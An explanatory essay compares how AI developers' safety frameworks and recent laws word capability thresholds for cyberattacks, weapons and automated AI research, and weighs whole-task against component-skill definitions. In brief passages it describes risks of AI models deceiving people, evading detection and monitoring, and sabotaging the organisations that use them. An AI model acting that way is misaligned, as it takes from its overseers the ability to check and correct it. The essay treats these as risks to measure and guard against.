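# Should AI danger thresholds be set on whole tasks or on component skills?

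## What a capability threshold is, and the levels at which one can be set

A capability threshold is a written description of something an AI model might become able to do that would call for stronger safeguards. Companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models publish these thresholds, mostly for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, in frontier safety frameworks that state the protections each threshold requires. A developer has to decide whether a threshold should describe a complete task such as a cyberattack, one skill that the attack needs, or the estimated likelihood and harm of an attack.

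The choice between whole tasks and component skills makes a visible difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the July report on the model's safety tests, found that Sol could discover software vulnerabilities and build pieces of exploits (code that turns a flaw into unauthorised access), but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target without human help. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models for offensive cyber skills, reports a similar result. Sol exploited previously unknown flaws in real products but was "unreliable" at completing many kinds of operation by itself.

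Such a model has crossed a danger line set at writing exploits, but not one set at completing an attack on a well-defended network. OpenAI rated Sol "High" in cybersecurity, one level below the top of its scale, and released it with added safeguards.

### If a model can do this, then these safeguards

The organisation now called METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (September 2023). It asked developers to write down which observations would make further scaling unsafe, which protections they were relying on and how they would test for early warning signs. It also asked them to say what they would do, up to and including a pause, if a model passed the limit before the protections were ready. Anthropic (2023) released the first version of its policy the same month. That version paired levels of capability with required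 safeguards and, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time.

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) states the logic most plainly. If a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. In the paper's example, X is the ability to coach someone through producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Y requires that even determined users reliably fail to get such coaching from the model, and that terrorists be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the trained numbers that would let them run it without the developer's restrictions. People who expect models to gain this ability next year can make the commitment, and so can people who expect they never will,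 since the sceptics think it will require little of them beyond testing.

Sixteen companies promised frameworks of this kind at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, and nine of those used capability thresholds, according to the updated edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an association of AI developers, capability thresholds were adopted as a compromise between thresholds based on computing power and thresholds based on risk. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but only loosely tied to danger. An estimate of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its size, is directly tied to danger but harder to make. Aviation regulators can limit catastrophic failures per flight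 hour because they have long records and know how aircraft fail. AI developers have no such records, but they can at least test a model's abilities today.

### Skill, step, task and job

The word "capability" can refer to quite different amounts of work, though. Publishing a scientific study is a harmless example with the same structure as dangerous tasks.

A component skill is an ability that the work draws on, often at several points, such as choosing the right statistical test, reading a methods section critically or noticing a mislabelled column of data. An examiner can check it with a question that takes minutes. A step is a stage that produces something the next stage needs. In a research project, the steps are designing the study, getting ethical approval, recruiting participants, collecting the data, analysing them, writing the paper and answering the reviewers. Each step uses many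 skills, and a mistake in one can carry over unnoticed into the next. The whole task runs from the initial question to the published article, and can be fully tested only by seeing whether it produces a sound article.

A job is larger still, because it combines many tasks that one worker has to coordinate. A scientist runs several studies at once, reviews other people's papers, trains students, applies for grants and decides which questions deserve a study. She also uses what she learns from one task in another, so a measurement that fails in the spring can change the grant proposal she writes in the autumn. A model that could produce and publish a respectable study from start to finish might still be unable to replace her.

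A developer sets a component threshold on a skill or a step, and a whole-task threshold on a complete task or a complete job, such as the work of an AI research team. Whether something is a step or a whole task depends partly on whose work it is. Data analysis is a step for a scientist but the whole task for a statistician she hires to do it. An exploit is one step for an intruder but a finished product for a researcher who collects a bounty on it.

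A model can reach OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, "Critical", through either a component skill or a whole task. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model must either develop working exploits for many hardened systems without human intervention or devise and execute complete attacks on hardened targets. In September 2026 OpenAI judged that a newer model, Astra, had reached Critical, citing evidence about exploits. OpenAI would have needed different evidence if its framework had only the complete-attack condition.

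### Uplift and bottlenecks

In many threat scenarios (step-by-step accounts of how someone could use a model, or be harmed by it, that end in severe damage), a person does the work with the model's help. The relevant measure is then uplift, the increase in what people achieve with the model over what they achieve without it. If 10 of every 100 new graduate students publish a study within two years without the model, and 25 do with its help, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Uplift also depends on what other resources the group without the model may use. It is smaller when those students have a good library and a search engine than when they have neither.

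Some kinds of help produce little or no uplift. If most of the students fail because they cannot recruit enough participants, recruitment is the bottleneck, the step that stops most people from completing the task. A model that only polishes their prose will barely change how many of them publish, but an otherwise mediocre model that is good at recruitment could change it a lot. Which step is the bottleneck is a factual question about where people fail, and experts can get it wrong.

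OpenAI relies on a claim of this kind in biology. It hypothesises that a main obstacle for novices who want to create a known biological threat is practical laboratory ability, especially troubleshooting and the tacit knowledge that scientists learn at the bench and seldom write down. It bases its tests for that threshold on this hypothesis.

### Defining a threshold and deciding that a model has crossed it

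Defining a danger is separate from choosing the trigger, meaning the test result or judgement that a developer uses in practice to decide that a model has reached it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists setting thresholds and assessing models against them as separate parts of a framework, and a developer need not do both at the same level. For example, a university might define an independent researcher as someone who can publish a study, which is a whole task, but use a written exam in statistics, which tests only a component skill, as the trigger for deciding who qualifies.

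OpenAI's biology threshold works much like the university's exam. OpenAI defines "High" as meaningful help to novices in creating known severe threats, so the threshold is set on a whole task. To judge whether GPT-5.6 had reached it, OpenAI considered outside testing and earlier laboratory studies, and ran four sets of questions on laboratory work and troubleshooting. It based the cut-offs on human experts' scores. The cut-off for the virology questions was 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Sol got 55.5%. The models passed three of the four cut-offs. OpenAI treated the GPT-5.6 family as High as a precaution, but said further laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

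Developers test for this indirectly because nobody can run the experiment that would match the definition. In that experiment, as the Carnegie Endowment primer describes it, researchers would give determined amateurs basic equipment and a model, tell them to produce and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. A developer can instead have participants attempt the hardest parts of the work with a harmless substitute, which is slow and expensive. It can also have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel. This helps show which steps are hardest and where advice helps most, but it doesn't measure any existing model. Or the developer can give the model a quiz. When the primer appeared in September 2024, quizzes and other simple tests were the most common choice.

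Failing a quiz is much stronger evidence about whether a model can do the whole task than passing one. If the task requires a skill the model lacks, the model can't do the task alone or supply that skill to a person who also lacks it. If the model has the skill, very little follows, because the task requires other things as well. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, built a testing scheme around this asymmetry. For each threshold, which he calls a tripwire, he proposed a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within about a year. For example, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Evaluators then design tests that are easier to run and that cover things the limit eval requires. A model that fails these would very probably fail the limit eval, so evaluators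 don't need to run it. A model that passes the limit eval might still fall short in the real world, but there would be no practical way left to check, and Karnofsky thinks the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the danger is real.

The scheme works well while models fail the quick tests. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it reported that its models had come to pass most of the quick biology tests. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't a strong argument that the risk was high either. The company had supported a lengthy laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It concluded that pre-set capability levels were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected.

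A developer in this position has to choose between risking an early alarm, which brings in safeguards before they are needed, and risking a late alarm, which comes after the danger has arrived. Anthropic chose to apply the safeguards while still uncertain. OpenAI did something similar with Astra in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level on preliminary tests. It delayed parts of the model's development and release before it had reached a firm conclusion. OpenAI acted on its judgement that it could not rule out the danger, without requiring a model to complete an attack first.

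### Three ways of assessing a model

The most systematic account of current testing practice is the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which groups the methods into three types.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough to release. For example, if the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer infers that it poses no greater biological risk. The tests are mostly automatic and take days. They measure danger only indirectly, and the inference becomes weaker as models get close to a threshold, where a small gain in score might reflect a large gain in dangerous capability.

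A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model has abilities that experts believe would remove an obstacle to severe harm. OpenAI's virology questions are a test of this kind, and the Forum cites an earlier use of such questions as an example. For models near a threshold, the assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. It can show that risk is low by showing that an obstacle remains, provided that the experts picked the right obstacle. The Forum also points out that testing models one at a time can miss a risk, because an attacker could use one model for ideas and another to put them into practice, and so overcome obstacles that neither model could overcome alone.

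In a threat simulation assessment, evaluators stage substantial segments of a threat scenario from end to end. They might ask novices to carry out a safe imitation of a core sequence of steps, some with the model and some without, and measure the uplift. Or they might have a model try to find flaws in a test environment and chain them into a full attack. Evaluators don't have to guess in advance which step is the bottleneck. The Forum regards this as the most direct measure of risk widely available, but so expensive that developers may not be able to apply it to every model. It can also understate or overstate the risk. A study with too few participants can miss a real effect, while even a well-run study gives participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which real attackers would have to find for themselves.

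The Forum suggests using the three types in order, starting with the one that takes the fewest resources. For a model well behind the frontier, the relative comparison is usually enough. If it isn't, the developer looks for a remaining bottleneck. If the developer can't identify one, it runs a simulation to estimate the size of the risk and check whether the proposed safeguards would be enough. The Forum adds that developers often run the types in parallel or go back and forth between them. For example, developers can use a simulation to find what score on a bottleneck test corresponds to real success.

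It also concedes that "there isn't always a precise line" between bottleneck assessments and threat simulations. A test of one laboratory procedure is plainly a bottleneck assessment and a rehearsal of the entire scenario is plainly a simulation, but a test of three consecutive procedures could be called either. In such cases, the difference between testing components and testing the whole is how many steps the evaluators combine before they look at the result. The Forum also leaves open how capable a model must be before it warrants additional safeguards, which a threshold has to specify.

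### Three positions

The disagreement is first of all about definitions, and someone who holds one of the positions below may still accept a test at another level as a trigger. On the whole-task view, the threshold should be set at the point where a model, or a person using it, can complete a harmful task or an entire job from start to finish. On the component view, it should be set at the skills and steps the task requires, above all at the bottleneck. On the scenario-risk view, a developer should write out the full threat scenario, estimate how likely and how harmful it would be once the model is available, and set the threshold at a level of that estimated risk.

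## How the main frameworks and laws word their thresholds

Few published thresholds fit only one of these three positions. The simplest way to classify a threshold is by what a company would have to find before declaring that a model had crossed it: that someone could now finish a weapon or an attack, that the model had a particular skill, or that severe harm had become likely enough to act on. Many texts join two conditions with an "or" or an "and". A model crosses an "or" threshold as soon as it meets the easier condition, but must meet both to cross an "and" threshold.

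### Anthropic on AI research: from an afternoon's work to a whole staff

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to keep copies of itself running without human help. In October 2024 the company demoted it to a "checkpoint", according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). It had decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not call for stronger safeguards. A model reaches the checkpoint when it can independently do a wide range of software engineering tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. At that point Anthropic would begin testing for the AI research thresholds and aim to have better security nearly ready.

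Like the quick tests in Karnofsky's scheme, the checkpoint was useful mainly for ruling out dangerous capabilities. Anthropic considered failure on these tasks enough to show that a model was below the company's AI research thresholds. By the definitions used here, the checkpoint tests a component, because each programming task, though complete in itself, is a small part of what a researcher does.

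The thresholds themselves were set on much larger units of work. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The lower one covered a whole job. A model would cross it if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic".

The upper threshold was a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", a measure that combines growth in computing power with improvements in method. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power used to train frontier models grew 4.2 times a year, while better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8 and improvements made after training a factor of about 3. Multiplied together, these give roughly 35 times a year. The company would treat the threshold as crossed if it observed or projected two years of progress at this rate in a single year, an increase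 of 35² times (about 1,200, which Anthropic rounds to 1,000). The threshold describes the speed of the whole field, which a company can only observe or forecast, rather than anything a model can do.

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed the entry-level threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite. Version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, has a single threshold for AI research, which a model can cross in two ways.

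One test is substitution: the models must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. This is a far higher bar than replacing one junior researcher. A model that could replace only nine in ten of these staff would not meet it, nor would a model that could replace all of them at ten times the cost.

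The other is acceleration. Anthropic would have to see or expect AI progress at double the rate it would otherwise predict. That pace must also be double the fastest rate the field had sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that a continuing trend would probably bring even greater acceleration. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times, so a year at double the rate would bring a gain of 81 times.

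Anthropic has clarified this wording twice. In April 2026 it explained that it meant doubling progress itself, not researchers' productivity, since twice the input need not yield twice the output. In July it considered a case in which AI research would have slowed to half its old pace because the easy gains had run out, but AI tools kept it at the old pace. AI would then have doubled the speed of research without any visible acceleration. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the slowdown might go on cancelling out the speed-up. It wants to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

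In less than two years, Anthropic's stated bar moved from a junior researcher to an entire research staff, and its policy no longer includes the early test that was easy to run. Anthropic seems aware of the gap. It notes beside the threshold that it may be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds", which would bring in less demanding versions of the same protections, but it has not written any.

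Anthropic also does not name the tests that would show that a threshold has been crossed. It says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about them, and asks developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe. It dropped fixed tests in October 2024, saying they might miss new risks or lead to too much caution. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and would like third parties to judge. The meaning of its AI research threshold is quite precise, but readers cannot yet tell which result would lead the company to declare it crossed.

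### Anthropic on weapons and sabotage

Anthropic's lower weapons threshold, which is a whole-task threshold based on uplift, has changed much less. It covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and deploy them. The 2025 version also covered nuclear and radiological weapons, and the 2026 version adds that the weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage.

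In a footnote to the 2025 version, however, Anthropic said that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold and kept a confidential list of particular capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its protections. The company could therefore act on a component skill, even though the public threshold described the whole task.

The threshold for novel weapons has moved towards a component skill, the opposite direction from the one for AI research. In 2025 it was set at substantial uplift to a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic defined this as raising a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state weapons team. In May 2026 the company revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The threshold now depends on whether a model can substitute for the scarce human expertise that Anthropic believes is the main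 barrier to developing such weapons.

That first sentence describes a bottleneck. The next one explains it in terms of the whole task: with the model, a well-resourced team could design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise have required recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. "Well-resourced" means, for example, having millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The harm must be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. "Otherwise" refers to a world with nothing better than the AI models of 2023. The threshold therefore combines a component skill with a whole task, since the model has to supply expertise, and enough of it for the team to finish. If Anthropic is wrong about the bottleneck, and such teams mostly fail for some other reason, a model could replace the specialist without meeting the threshold.

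Another Anthropic threshold covers AI systems that might sabotage the organisations using them. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge, to the point where they could "plausibly" make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. This is the closest Anthropic comes to a scenario-risk threshold, although it puts no number on plausibility. The threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what the model can do. The same model could cross it if a company let the model help train and test its successors, but would not if the company used it only to draft letters.

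Version 3.4 has no threshold for cyberattacks. In 2025 Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability to keep assessing, with examples ranging from finding chains of unknown flaws to running large, hard-to-detect intrusions. It declined to set a threshold because the same abilities might be so useful for defence that stronger safeguards would be unnecessary.

### OpenAI's either-or thresholds

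OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its safety policy, has the most detailed cyber thresholds. It sets two levels in each domain. A "High" capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing the model. A "Critical" capability opens a new kind of route to severe harm, with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place even during development. OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical models, so it promised to halt further development of any such model until it had. The first version also had Low and Medium levels. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, one could call those two levels non-functional because every model OpenAI would make is at least Low.

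OpenAI derives its thresholds from threat scenarios, which it calls threat models, but the thresholds themselves describe abilities. It sets thresholds for a capability only if someone can trace a plausible path from that capability to severe harm and if tests can measure it.

In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating complete operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. A model can likewise reach Critical through either exploits or complete attacks. The exploits must cover every level of severity and target "zero-day" flaws, which the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The attacks must follow new strategies, and the model must need no more than a high-level goal to carry them out.

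The exploit condition requires exploits of every severity across many hardened systems, so it isn't simply an easier version of the attack condition. A model could meet it and still be poor at moving through a network unnoticed or deciding what to take. Another model might complete attacks using stolen passwords and badly configured machines without ever writing a new exploit. OpenAI would have to treat both models as Critical because the conditions are joined by "or".

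OpenAI also covers the ability to carry out a long attack from start to finish in a separate category, "Long-range autonomy". This means completing a long enough sequence of actions without human direction to carry out a threat scenario such as a cyberattack, including deceiving people where necessary. In 2025 this was a research category with no threshold of its own, but OpenAI warned that a model with both this ability and High cyber skills might get around the monitoring the company relies on to manage every other risk.

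OpenAI sets its biology thresholds on whole tasks. The High threshold compares the help a model gives novices with what they could get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, connected to laboratory equipment, it completes the full production cycle of a regulated or new threat without human intervention. OpenAI's baseline predates ChatGPT, whereas Anthropic allows its comparison group the models or online resources of 2023, so the same model could show a larger uplift by OpenAI's definition.

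On AI self-improvement, a model reaches High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. The threshold refers to a job, but a model can meet it without replacing anyone, and humans still run the research. OpenAI intends it as an early warning and wants to have made significant progress, by the time a model reaches High, on the safety and security investments it will need at Critical.

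OpenAI defines Critical as fully automated AI research. The "leading indicator" is an agent that works as a research scientist at a superhuman level. The "lagging indicator" is a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace kept up for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which would have to take only four weeks.

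OpenAI's fivefold pace is a much higher bar than Anthropic's twofold one, although the companies measure progress differently. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain, so a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain. A year at five times the rate would bring a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold. Progress at three times the old rate could cross Anthropic's threshold, if automation plausibly explained it, without reaching OpenAI's lagging indicator.

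*Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that both of OpenAI's indicators are triggered too late, since even the leading one requires a model that already does AI research better than the best humans. The essay proposes that developers halt when a model's time horizon passes two months, meaning it completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person that long, and that an independent body do the measuring. This would be an earlier and more measurable threshold of the kind that Anthropic says might be sensible. Two months is about 330 working hours, around 40 times the upper end of Anthropic's old checkpoint. The objection is stronger against the Critical level alone than against High and Critical together, because OpenAI created High to give warning. However, the only safeguard that High requires for self-improvement is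 better security.

All of this wording is due to change. OpenAI told reporters on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds that the company had once only imagined. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted the same day, the company promised to bring its safeguards together across training and release and to better reflect the capabilities of future models. OpenAI gave no new thresholds, and it applied the existing one to Astra two weeks later.

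The rewrite may lean towards scenario risk. In late September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

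### Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon

Google DeepMind comes closest to defining thresholds by risk. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets the cyber threshold at enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. Applying this definition requires some estimate of both the probability of harm and its size. The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has the same form, but concerns uplift to actors with low to medium resources in a set of reference scenarios.

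Google DeepMind defines its main AI research threshold on a whole task. A model reaches it if it can fully automate the work of "any team" of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. "Any team" could mean every team, which would put the bar close to Anthropic's but with a stricter condition on cost, or just one team, which would make it much lower. A separate threshold applies once the use of AI has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates.

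Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to the scenarios that could produce them. One cyber outcome is the automated, end-to-end compromise of a company-sized network protected according to best practice. A model is Critical if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of these scenarios, and High if it gives significant uplift on key tasks needed for a scenario without enabling the whole scenario. Meta therefore sets its lower threshold on components and its higher one on the whole task.

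Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, from the same month, sets a cyber threshold wholly on a component. A model meets it if it would enable a moderately skilled person to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate the development and use of exploits for them, even if nobody completes an attack. Amazon's weapons threshold, by contrast, is met if a non-expert could reliably produce and deploy a weapon. These three companies may have revised their 2025 texts since.

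| Developer | Domain and level | Short wording | Level of definition | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic training make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon | Whole-task | July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Replaces scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team can complete the work | Mixed | July 2026 (revised May 2026) |
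| Anthropic | Sabotage by AI systems | Could plausibly raise the odds of a global catastrophe, given its access and use | Scenario-risk | July 2026 |
| Anthropic | AI research | Replaces the entire research staff at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles | Whole-task, or an observed outcome | July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, High | Helps novices create known threats | Whole-task | April 2025 |
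| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a new threat, or completes the production cycle alone | Whole-task | April 2025 |
| OpenAI | Cyber, High | Automates complete operations, or the finding and exploiting of flaws | Mixed | April 2025 |
| OpenAI | Cyber, Critical | Develops zero-day exploits for many hardened systems, or conducts novel complete attacks | Mixed | April 2025 |
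| OpenAI | AI self-improvement, High | Equals a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Mixed | April 2025 |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement, Critical | Superhuman research scientist, or a model generation in a fifth of the time | Whole-task, or an observed outcome | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber | Enough uplift to add expected harm at a severe scale | Scenario-risk | September 2025 |
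| Google DeepMind | AI research, automation | Automates any AI research team at comparable cost | Whole-task | September 2025 |
| Meta | Cyber, Critical | Uniquely enables a catastrophic scenario, such as automated compromise of a protected network | Whole-task | February 2025 |
| Amazon | Cyber | Helps a moderately skilled person find and exploit new flaws | Component | February 2025 |

The risk domain is a better predictor than the company of whether a threshold is set on whole tasks or component skills. Every developer in the table defines full automation of AI research in terms of a complete job or team. OpenAI and Amazon explicitly include components in their cyber thresholds, perhaps because an exploit, unlike a single laboratory skill, can be valuable by itself. The weapons thresholds refer to finishing the work, even when they single out a bottleneck, as Anthropic's do.

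### What the law requires

Neither the European Union nor California tells developers whether to set thresholds on whole tasks or on component skills. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to define risk tiers for four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must define the tiers by what models can do, and may also use a model's tendencies, estimates of risk or other suitable measures. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. Developers can meet these requirements with tiers based on whole tasks, component skills or a mixture.

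California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The thresholds may have several tiers. The law sets the size of the harm at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, but it lets developers decide which capabilities could lead to that harm.

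OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with both, shows that the legal harm figure has little effect on how a threshold is worded. OpenAI's own policy defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that financial figure is at least a hundred times the legal one. Yet the Framework's top cyber tier, Tier 3, repeats the policy's Critical threshold almost word for word, and Tier 2 closely follows High. If OpenAI had calculated its thresholds from a level of harm, they should differ between the two documents because the harm levels are so different.

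The same document has the clearest example in these texts of a threshold that requires two capabilities together. A model reaches Tier 2 for loss of control only if its impact is broadly equivalent to that of an expert carrying out complex, sustained work and it can reliably evade detection under a variety of evaluation methods. A model that meets only one of these conditions stays in Tier 1. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It has no worked-out tiers for harmful manipulation, which it thinks developers can often address better by monitoring models after release.

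The EU code requires an unreached tier, which could soon affect OpenAI. Tier 3 is the highest cyber tier OpenAI has described, and its wording matches the threshold the company says Astra has met. If the code covers Astra, OpenAI would apparently need to add a Tier 4 and decide again whether to define it by a skill, a complete attack or an amount of risk.

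## The case for thresholds on whole tasks

If OpenAI writes a Tier 4 for cyberattacks, it has a simple reason to define that tier by a complete attack. An exploit harms nobody until someone uses it to get into a network, finds something worth stealing or breaking, and steals or breaks it. Advocates of whole-task thresholds build several arguments on this fact. Some arguments are about how to define the danger, and others are only about which test result should count as a trigger, so a developer can accept one and reject another.

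### Harm requires the complete task

Luca Righetti's argument rests on validity, or how well a test measures what its users want to know. In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024), he imagines the head of an AI company who wants to know whether a model could teach a layperson to make a biological weapon. The model does well on hard biology questions that a search engine can't answer. But making anything in biology also requires adapting a procedure to a particular laboratory, so the company tests whether the model can work out why an experiment failed. The model passes again, but a layperson still might not know what to ask, or might lack the manual skill to follow the advice. Even if the model then helps beginners with exercises in a real laboratory, experts could reasonably disagree about whether it could guide them through the whole project.

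The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes the same point about law: AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. In cybersecurity, *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) objects that many papers treat success on a benchmark task as direct evidence of risk. A score helps to show how reliably a model can do a task, but not how often attackers would choose to use that ability or how much damage would follow. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) asks for biological tests with more "ecological validity", meaning that test conditions resemble those in which the harm would happen.

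Many of the tests that companies run are far from testing whole tasks. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the published biology testing of eight companies for the research group Epoch AI. Automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. In one popular set, examiners plant errors in published laboratory procedures and ask the model to spot them. A good score is hard to interpret, since anyone misusing the procedure could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons.

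This is a good argument for defining the danger as a whole task, but a defender of component thresholds can reply that a threshold need not prove danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes capability thresholds as signs that a model has entered a phase of heightened risk, in which stronger safeguards may be warranted. One of its examples is PhD-level proficiency in biology. Such a sign may be enough to justify another round of testing or a minor precaution. Righetti has much more drastic measures in mind, such as pausing development, and for these he wants a test that shows the danger itself.

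Turning the argument into a trigger is harder, because nobody can lawfully or safely test some whole tasks, such as making a weapon. Righetti's answer is a hypothetical "gold standard" trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor and half only the internet. Each would get $50,000, perhaps three months, and access to a secure laboratory set up like a garage lab, and would otherwise work alone. For safety, the organisers could choose a virus they knew to be defective, have an expert supervise, and give the most dangerous steps to a trusted team working with law enforcement.

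But if someone else performs the most dangerous steps, the trial no longer covers the whole task. The organisers would have to judge separately whether the novices could have managed those steps, which would be a component assessment. A developer can therefore define a weapons threshold on the whole task, but will have to rely partly on component assessments to decide whether a model has crossed it. Thresholds for AI research don't have this problem, because a company can lawfully test a model on all the work of a research team.

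Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would go further than Righetti. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that many limits on the power of AI systems lie outside the systems, in the institutions and people that have to adopt them. They therefore consider capability thresholds "necessary but not always sufficient conditions for impact". This applies even to thresholds on whole tasks. A model that completes an attack in a test has shown a larger capability than one that writes an exploit, but the test doesn't show whether anyone will use the model to cause serious harm. Lukošiūtė and Swanda likewise want developers to assess the risk, and don't think a longer test would be enough.

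### Putting the steps together is a skill

Completing a long task requires planning the order of the work, noticing when a step has failed, recovering from it and using the results in later steps. A scientist who recruits only half the participants she wanted must change her analysis, and perhaps her question. A model could answer every exam question about statistics correctly and still, in her place, carry on with the old plan. Short tests don't measure these abilities because the examiner has already chosen the problem, supplied the materials and decided where the task ends.

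*RangeFactory* (2026), a paper about building cyber ranges automatically, offers fairly direct evidence. Its system joins environments that each contain a single vulnerability into larger simulated networks, so researchers can test the effect of lengthening the same attack route. The paper reports that success at the entry point "does not reliably translate" into completing the attack. Some of this gap would appear even if combining the steps required no skill, because a longer route has more places to fail. To isolate that skill, researchers would have to compare the results with a prediction based on the success rates for the separate steps.

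Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (May 2026) reports that people who used Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber models in real environments also found that the models might still need significant human expertise to work well. This suggests that the models lacked some of the ability to run an operation. But a skilled attacker could supply that ability and use the model for the rest. A developer's threshold that required the model to do everything alone would miss this danger.

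The developer can avoid the mistake by defining the whole task as something a person and a model complete together, as the weapons thresholds do. The argument from integration is then strongest when the user is a novice or the model acts by itself, because nobody competent is in charge. It is weakest when the user is an expert who needs only one missing part.

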